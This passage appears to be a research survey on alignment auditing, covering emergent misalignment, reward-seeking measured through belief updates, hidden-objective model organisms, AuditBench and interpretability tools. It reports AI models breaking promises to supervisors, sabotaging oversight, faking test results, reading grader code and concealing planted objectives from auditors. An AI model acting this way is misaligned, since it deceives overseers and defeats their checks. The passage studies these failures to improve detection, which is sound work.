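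Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on incorrect advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, among other things. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also caused emergent misalignment, even though a reward carries far less information than a written answer. The researchers suggest that training may draw on a representation the model already has.

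To look for it, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of GPT-4o. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activation on 44 test questions rose most after the bad training, and then steered the model with each one:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the model's state, d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A positive α adds the feature to the original model, and a negative one counteracts it in a misaligned model. The researchers limited α so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent. They found ten features that caused misalignment in the original GPT-4o and reduced it in the misaligned versions.

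The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona, responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Its increase in activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in their study. This activation also rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text. They think the new training amplifies a bad character because this makes bad advice more likely, but that it also brings out the rest of that character's behaviour.

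Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction of this kind without a sparse autoencoder, by subtracting a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this direction made an aligned model misbehave, and removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned, not only the one in which they had found it.

### Several ways to control one trait

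*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the search in four open models. The researchers trained each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good answers. In Gemma 3 27B, steering the original model with one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any of this training did. The best feature in Qwen2.5-7B reached only 16%. Of the 126 features that the researchers chose for their meaning, 25 caused coherent misalignment, while randomly chosen features almost never did.

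Different features produced different kinds of misbehaviour. When Vetter and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B one prompt and steered it with its three strongest features in turn, the answers were megalomaniac boasts, strict rules about gender and calls for mass mobilisation. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas a satire feature increased factual errors. Each type of bad training also produced its own mixture of misbehaviour, and no mixture matched the effect of a single feature.

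A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it more often sabotaged oversight and more often gave confident answers that depended on tools it did not have. Steering with a feature for deception made such answers more common, but steering with the toxic persona feature did not.

Successful steering is weaker evidence of where a trait is located than it seems. Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment in the medical version of Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.25% by amplifying a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to Wang and colleagues' work, describes a similar effect. The model presumably doesn't store malice in a feature for politeness. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the strength of a hostile character exceeds that of the usual assistant by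 more than 1, and the two strengths are 3 and 1. Lowering the first to 1.5 or raising the second to 2.5 would stop the misbehaviour, so neither intervention shows that the trait is held in the feature the researcher changed.

A shared direction also does not imply a shared mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that separately trained models may represent misalignment along similar directions but use different attention heads to produce it.

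There are also doubts about the phenomenon itself. Wang and colleagues restored GPT-4o's alignment almost completely with 120 examples of secure code, which suggests that training can switch the trait off as easily as on. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery in other models but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven. The model's activations on a test question before the bad training helped to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. A character amplified by narrow training thus seems to affect some situations much more than others, as one would expect if it competes with other influences.

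### Good behaviour that does not spread

Efforts to give a model a good character have had more mixed results. Jack Lindsey, first author on the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training a model on cases much like those in the test improved its score there but not in separate audits of its behaviour. Training it to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in the test to almost nothing, even though giving advice is a different task from acting well. Training on stories about AI systems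 that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

So narrow training in bad behaviour spread widely, while the narrowest training in good behaviour did not. One possible reason is that giving harmful advice requires an assistant to depart from its usual character, and it can easily do so by amplifying another character it already knows. A model trained to do well in one kind of dilemma can keep its usual character and learn to recognise the dilemma. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the models trained on insecure code failed to learn an equally narrow rule about code. But both sets of results are evidence against a single answer to whether traits are compact. The same model may acquire one trait as a general disposition and another as a response to particular cues, depending on how its developers trained it.

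### Neurons that predict wrong answers

A model's tendency to make things up, or hallucinate, might also have a single source. Earlier researchers found that the activity of fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons predicted when it would hallucinate on general-knowledge questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested whether such neurons predict hallucination across subjects.

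Five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions in each of six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and flaws in computer code. Each neuron's activation was multiplied by the length of the vector it writes. A classifier for each domain was then trained to predict from these values whether the model's answer was wrong, with a penalty that made it rely on few neurons.

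The classifiers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 0.5. They averaged 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and only 0.563 in other domains, although those for law and science worked fairly well on each other's questions (0.70 and 0.72). Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that models hallucinate through different pathways in different domains.

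However, the evidence for separate pathways is weak. Setting the selected neurons to zero in three of the models changed the rate of wrong answers by only about 0.2 percentage points. This suggests the neurons indicate errors but cause few of them, and errors with a common cause can have different indicators. The tasks also had different answer formats. One classifier trained on code did much worse than chance on moral questions, with an AUROC of 0.21. The researchers see this as a sign of conflicting mechanisms, but the classifier could have got the same result by mainly detecting when the model was about to say "yes", if "yes" was usually wrong for code and right for moral questions. And many of the "hallucinations" were ordinary mistakes, such as misjudging the sentiment of a financial news item, which nobody would expect to have a single source.

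### Siding with the grader

A model trained by reinforcement learning might come to pursue high scores from its grader, the automated process that rates its answers. This would be a goal in the full sense, but it is hard to detect because a model with this goal behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards that behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which stated that OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and its leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate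 an example. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f and the leadership does not − rate of f when the preferences are reversed

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The grader's preference must conflict with someone else's, because a model that learned only what the grader prefers might adopt that preference because it believed users wanted the same. For their main results, the researchers converted each rate to log odds so that styles that were already very common or very rare could still show a change.

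To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. The gaps matched the authority each version was trained to please in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader over users on three of the four sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whether the opposing authority was the users, the leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between those other authorities changed much less. A general improvement in remembering the documents is an unlikely explanation, because it should have affected all the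 pairs.

The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could only complete its task by using the tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completing tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

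The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewards completing tasks made little difference. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made the model honest in most cases. An evaluator who saw that honesty could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's character.

These results come from one training run. The gap clearly grew on short Python tasks and in the test with the promise, but the evidence was mixed for longer programming tasks and tasks with a moral dilemma. In those settings, the models may have failed to recall the documents or been less inclined to satisfy the grader.

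### A key that opens nothing

Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness in general. Some judge an agent relative to its abilities, so that a failure caused by lack of skill does not count as lack of a goal. Others test how well they can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it maximises a particular utility function. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of behaviour with an examination of the model's activations.

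The agent, the open model GPT-OSS-20B, received a complete text map of a small maze and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. It did worse in larger mazes and in those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key, now useless, in the maze. The agent still picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When a maze had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association. In shard theory, the association would be a second motive, activated by the sight of a key, that competes with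 the goal in the instructions.

The researchers trained probes to decode the agent's internal map of the maze from its activations. The decoded maps were blurred, but usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map, so the agent may often have been pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate map.

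That conclusion needs some caution. The agent's moves were optimal on the real map 87% of the time and on the decoded map only 82.5% of the time, so the decoded map predicted its behaviour less well overall. Some of the agent's errors would also look optimal on a badly decoded map by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open maze. The probes that worked best were nonlinear, so they may have done some of the computation themselves, as in the early work on Othello-GPT. Patching activations to move the goal changed the agent's actions only when every layer was patched at once.

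Even a perfect map would show only where the agent has to go. The prompt set the goal's location, and changing it would send the agent somewhere else without altering whatever makes it follow instructions. So an auditor cannot use a decoded target to learn what makes the agent follow instructions.

### One goal or a habit that applies widely?

A model can exploit its grader without having a goal that involves the grader. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped. This habit would earn reward in many programming tasks, but it would not change if the model came to believe that the grader prefers single quotation marks. Late versions of o3 did change their style in response to such beliefs. On some tests, both early and late versions also looked for the grader's code and read it in up to a third of samples.

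Højmark and colleagues found further evidence in two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. For one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating methods these models had learned, so the training must have taught them something more general than those methods. Behaviour that changes with a model's beliefs about what earns approval fits the definition of a goal, at least in the situations the researchers tested.

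It is less clear that there is only one such goal. The method treats anything that scores or monitors the model as a grader, so several motives could produce the same gap. Redwood Research argues that some similar motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself. For example, a model might care about passing visible tests in one setting and about satisfying a human reviewer in another. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like an effort to do well in training and evaluations.

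Højmark and colleagues treat a model as reward-seeking only within a particular range of situations. They suggest that a model might follow rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary conversation and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. In the formula for shards, the weight on the grader's approval would then be large for programming tasks and small for conversation. If varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, as van der Weij and colleagues predict, that weight could become large in more and more situations. The model would then look increasingly as if it were pursuing one goal, even if it had at first sought the grader's approval in only a few kinds of task.

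Evidence from inside the models could help decide between these possibilities. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently according to how easily it could exploit them for reward. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. To test whether the same representation works across tasks, researchers could find the directions that represent the grader's preference in the coding-style tasks, then remove them while the model decides whether to keep its promise. If the 78-point gap mostly disappeared, the two behaviours would have a common cause. If the gap remained even though removing the directions eliminated the preference for the grader's coding style, reward-seeking would look more like separate habits that happen to favour the same authority.

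## How to audit a model's goals under each account

An alignment audit is a systematic search for unwanted goals or tendencies in a trained model. Suppose an auditor catches a coding assistant faking a test result. If one representation drives the model's dishonesty everywhere, the finding is also evidence about how the model will draft contracts and answer medical questions, and one repair may fix the dishonesty in all three areas. If the assistant instead has a narrow rule that applies only to failing tests in Python, the auditor has learned almost nothing about contracts, and the value of the audit depends on how many kinds of situation it covers.

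### What 300 tests can find

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations, and an auditor tests 300 situations chosen at random. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The audit is equally good at detecting a problem under both accounts, whether the failures have one cause or fifty, but the accounts differ in how much a repair achieves. If there is one cause, repairing it removes the whole problem. If there are 50 separate causes, each producing failures in 0.02% of situations, an audit of 300 situations has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.9998³⁰⁰) of meeting any particular one. The auditor will find about three on average, and repairing those leaves about 94% of the problem.

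Causes need not be equally common. If cause i produces failures in a share pᵢ of situations, and p is the total failure rate, the share of the problem that remains after n tests and perfect repairs is on average

Σ (pᵢ / p)(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, added up over all the causes

The table applies this to three cases, each with a total failure rate of 1%. In the middle case, one cause produces half of the failures and 50 rare causes together produce the other half.

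| Tests | One cause | One common and 50 rare causes | 50 equal causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% left | 60% left | 94% left |
| 3,000 | 0% | 37% | 55% |
| 15,000 | 0% | 11% | 5% |

(The 5% in the first column is the chance that the auditor sees no failure and so repairs nothing.)

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, that the auditor recognises every failure and that each repair removes its whole cause. Each assumption can fail. If the 300 tests are 30 rewordings of each of ten situations, and rewording never changes the result, the auditor has in effect run ten tests and has only a 10% chance of seeing a failure. If the model recognises tests and misbehaves in them a tenth as often as in real use, even 300 independent tests give only a 26% chance. A repair can also be too narrow, as when Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases that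 closely resembled one test.

An auditor can also test where they guess the model is likely to fail. These targeted tests can find causes of failure that 15,000 random tests would miss, but their failure rate doesn't estimate the failure rate in use.

If 300 random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1% in situations like those tested, however the model is organised internally. To extend that conclusion to an untested subject, an auditor has to assume that the model's behaviour there has the same causes.

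### One aim behind many exploits

Researchers test audits by giving auditors a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained one to exploit biases in reward models (the networks that score a language model's answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

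*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The successful methods included behavioural attacks, sparse autoencoders and searches of the model's training data. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting which autoencoder features were active.

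Marks and colleagues also had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal information that a model has learned to withhold in the assistant role. A model may therefore conceal an objective in only some of the contexts where the objective affects its output, so an auditor may be able to find it by testing the model outside the assistant role.

This model is a good test of the two accounts because its behaviour looks like a collection of unrelated habits. An auditor could find ten of its exploits, report them as separate quirks and miss the aim behind them. Anthropic later published an open version, based on Llama 3.3 70B, which learned of 52 reward-model biases from invented documents. *open source replication of the auditing game model organism* reports that this version also pursued the aim in tests unlike its training, which separate habits would not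 easily explain.

However, the researchers built much of this unity into the documents, which presented the 52 biases as things that reward models favour. The model could therefore learn one aim that covered them all. A model that learned to exploit the same biases one at a time, through trial and error, might never connect them.

Later audits with known answers used automated investigators. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an automated agent worked together to audit five models. They identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and did not flag the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to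 conceal this, so the test was easier than the one Marks and colleagues set.

### Fifty-six models and fourteen behaviours

A single test model cannot show which auditing methods work in general, so AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally.

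Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways. The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

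| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues varied texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Target writes varied user messages | 53.2% |
| Target continues replies that begin in varied ways | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second model wrote many different prompts for the target. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three methods, it did no better than with ordinary chat, partly because it often didn't use the methods. It never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The extra prompts helped by covering more situations, which an auditor needs to do if the behaviours are local.

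How researchers had planted a behaviour mattered about as much as which tool the investigator used. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool raised the success rate on the hardest group by more than 2.1 points. Tools that examine or alter a model's activations raised success on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on average they slightly lowered it for models with the stronger training against confessing.

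A model trained on documents about its behaviour is easier to audit than one trained on demonstrations, perhaps because the documents describe the behaviour explicitly, while demonstrations only show it case by case. Alternatively, the model may simply reproduce the format of its training documents when it continues a text. In either case, a high audit success rate may reflect how the model learned the behaviour more than how it produces it.

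Finding a clue was often easier than interpreting it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed that features for the input and output formats of competitive programming were active, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. On another model, which opposed AI regulation, the autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16.

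Some planted behaviours may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against the ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their stated behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the ordinary model. An investigator using a good method could therefore still miss a behaviour that hardly occurs.

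AuditBench also doesn't address the main question of this section, which is whether an auditor can tell ten symptoms of one goal from ten separate rules. Each model has one planted behaviour, and the benchmark measures whether an auditor can find it.

### Searching what other models cannot explain

An auditor who opens up a new model faces tens of thousands of features, nearly all of them ordinary. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to remove the ordinary ones first. They train one sparse dictionary on several reference models together, which makes the features those models share into a baseline. For a new model with activation h, they fit only a linear map D from the dictionary's features z to the new activations. What the baseline cannot reproduce is the residual

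r = h − Dz

They then train a second, smaller sparse autoencoder on r and look for suspicious features there.

Their pool contained five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. They built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, and used each to audit the omitted model. They planted three objectives in both audited models: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

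A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, which used three random seeds for each target. On the Mistral versions, the best matching feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a dictionary trained jointly on the target and one other model. Both alternatives also needed 400 million training tokens for each target, while the atlas, once built, needed about 53,000 tokens and 360 transcripts. Suppressing six of the residual features while the model wrote its answers reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero, but could also make the answers generic.

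Wu and Che ranked the features by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the planted behaviour than on harmless ones. The audit was therefore not fully blind, since the auditor already had prompts that triggered the behaviour every time. The method located the features behind a visible behaviour, but somebody still had to find the situations in which it appeared.

The residual also contains much more than hidden goals. On general text, the atlas failed to reproduce 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations and 73% of the variation in Qwen's. If all the reference models flatter their users, flattery becomes part of the baseline and will not appear in the residual. This is a serious gap, because developers use similar data and training methods and may well produce models with similar flaws.

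In an audit of Qwen with no planted objective, Wu and Che found residual features associated with emergency powers and law and order. Suppressing them reduced refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order framing on a set of social questions from 100% to 42%. Answers about mathematics, recipes and other unrelated subjects hardly changed. One intervention affected two kinds of political behaviour, but nobody can tell how much of the cause it captured, because there is no known answer to compare it with.

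### Are planted goals easier to find than natural ones?

Wu and Che planted their objectives with adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. A goal that develops over a long training run could be spread much more widely through the model. If planted goals are unusually compact, success at finding them overstates how well methods that examine a model's internals would find one that developed this way.

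Narrow training leaves an unusually clear trace in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with planted facts, habits or flaws. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. The difference pointed to the subject of the extra training even though the texts were unrelated to it. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations of a model with false beliefs about baking made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist.

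An automated investigator given this information and allowed five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator without the information identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training left little or no such trace.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a constant push towards cakes lowers the error on all of them, so the model learns that push. In two of the three models they examined, removing the push made predictions worse on the training texts but better on ordinary text. Narrow training can therefore create a representation that is active everywhere, even if natural training would not.

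Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters by using several methods to give small models (about a billion parameters) the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the answers of another model with the quirk. The quirk also tended to be hard to find when it was worked into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise.

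More realistic models are sometimes easier to interpret, though. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases about patients' race, sex and age in medical models. Among models with a racial bias, the activations revealed more about the bias in those that kept more of their medical accuracy. Among models with a bias about sex, the activations revealed less in those that kept more of their general conversational ability.

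The clearest contrast comes from behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected answers from ordinary models and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were "a" and "b".

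The researchers then asked a strong language model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a tool that describes activations in words did not improve its predictions, although the same kinds of tool had helped in audits of planted behaviours. The tools usually revealed the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The verbal descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

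The cases in this comparison differ in more than whether a behaviour was planted. Most of these behaviours were errors or oddities caused by something in the prompt, rather than hidden goals, and the predictor could already read the whole conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering and patching, because intervening would come close to running the experiment the predictor had to forecast.

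There is good evidence that some planted behaviours are unusually easy to read, but much less evidence about whether natural goals are compact. A goal could have a single representation that is active only when the model detects an opportunity to pursue it. Minder and colleagues' method would find no constant trace of such a goal, but a single repair might still remove it. Emergent misalignment also suggests that training can amplify a fairly compact trait that the model already had.

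A better test would use models whose flaws developed in a realistic way. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* recommends creating test models through training that could plausibly produce the same flaw in practice, because their internal representations should be roughly similar to those of the real target. Auditors could also practise on OpenAI's o3, which has a tendency to please graders that nobody deliberately trained into it.

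### Testing a finding in other domains

An auditor can begin without knowing which account is right and test this during the audit. The test is whether a finding in one domain predicts behaviour in others, and whether fixing the problem in that domain also changes behaviour elsewhere. For the coding assistant that fakes test results, the procedure could go as follows.

1. Divide the model's uses into domains, such as coding, contracts and medicine, and set some of them aside.
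2. Collect failures in coding and edit the prompts to find out what triggers them. The result should be a specific claim, such as "the model fakes success when it cannot finish a task and expects nobody to check".
3. Use this claim to predict where the model will fail in the other domains, before running any tests there. If the auditor has found an internal feature associated with the failures, test whether its activity predicts them too.
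4. Suppress the feature, or retrain the model on the coding failures alone, and measure the failure rate in every domain.
5. Repeat the procedure starting from another domain, because a repair may carry over in only one direction.

The result of step 4 can be expressed as

transfer = (share of failures removed in the other domain) / (share removed in the original domain)

Suppose the repair lowers the failure rate from 10% to 1% in coding, from 8% to 2% in contracts, and not at all in medicine. It removed 90% of the failures in coding and 75% in contracts, so transfer is 0.83 to contracts and zero to medicine. The auditor can treat coding and contracts largely as one problem but has to search medicine separately.

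The prediction in step 3 matters because control alone can mislead, as it did with the politeness feature in Gemma 2. A repair that makes the model refuse difficult requests will reduce failures everywhere, so the auditor also needs to test the model on harmless tasks and compare the repair with an equally strong change to unrelated features. An auditor can be more confident of a common cause if the feature is active before failures in several domains, if suppressing it prevents those failures, and if strengthening it produces more of the same kind.

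Questioning the model may help with step 2. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. In long tasks, they later told both the original and the trained model to pursue an objective, such as booking only one airline's flights, and to keep it confidential. When questioned, the original model always denied having a secret objective, while the trained one almost always admitted it and rarely confessed to one it did not have.

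So honesty about small errors carried over to a very different setting. But the secret objectives were in the prompt, where the model could read them. A goal acquired in training may be harder to report, and a model that follows many local rules may have no overall goal to report. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict which edits would change their own answers, and the models could also do this on new kinds of prompt. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the original model's behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that the original had special knowledge of itself.

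Repairs also allow the auditor to estimate how much of the problem is still undiscovered. If one repair stops two failures, the auditor can provisionally count them as having the same cause. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, then gives

share of failures from undiscovered causes ≈ (causes seen exactly once) / (failures seen)

With 50 equally common causes and a total failure rate of 1%, 3,000 random tests would produce about 30 failures, and about 16 causes would appear exactly once. The estimated share of failures due to causes not yet seen is 16/30, or 53%, close to the true 55%. If all 30 failures had the same cause, the estimate would be zero. The estimate is unreliable with only three failures, and it will be too low if a repair is so broad that it stops failures with different causes.
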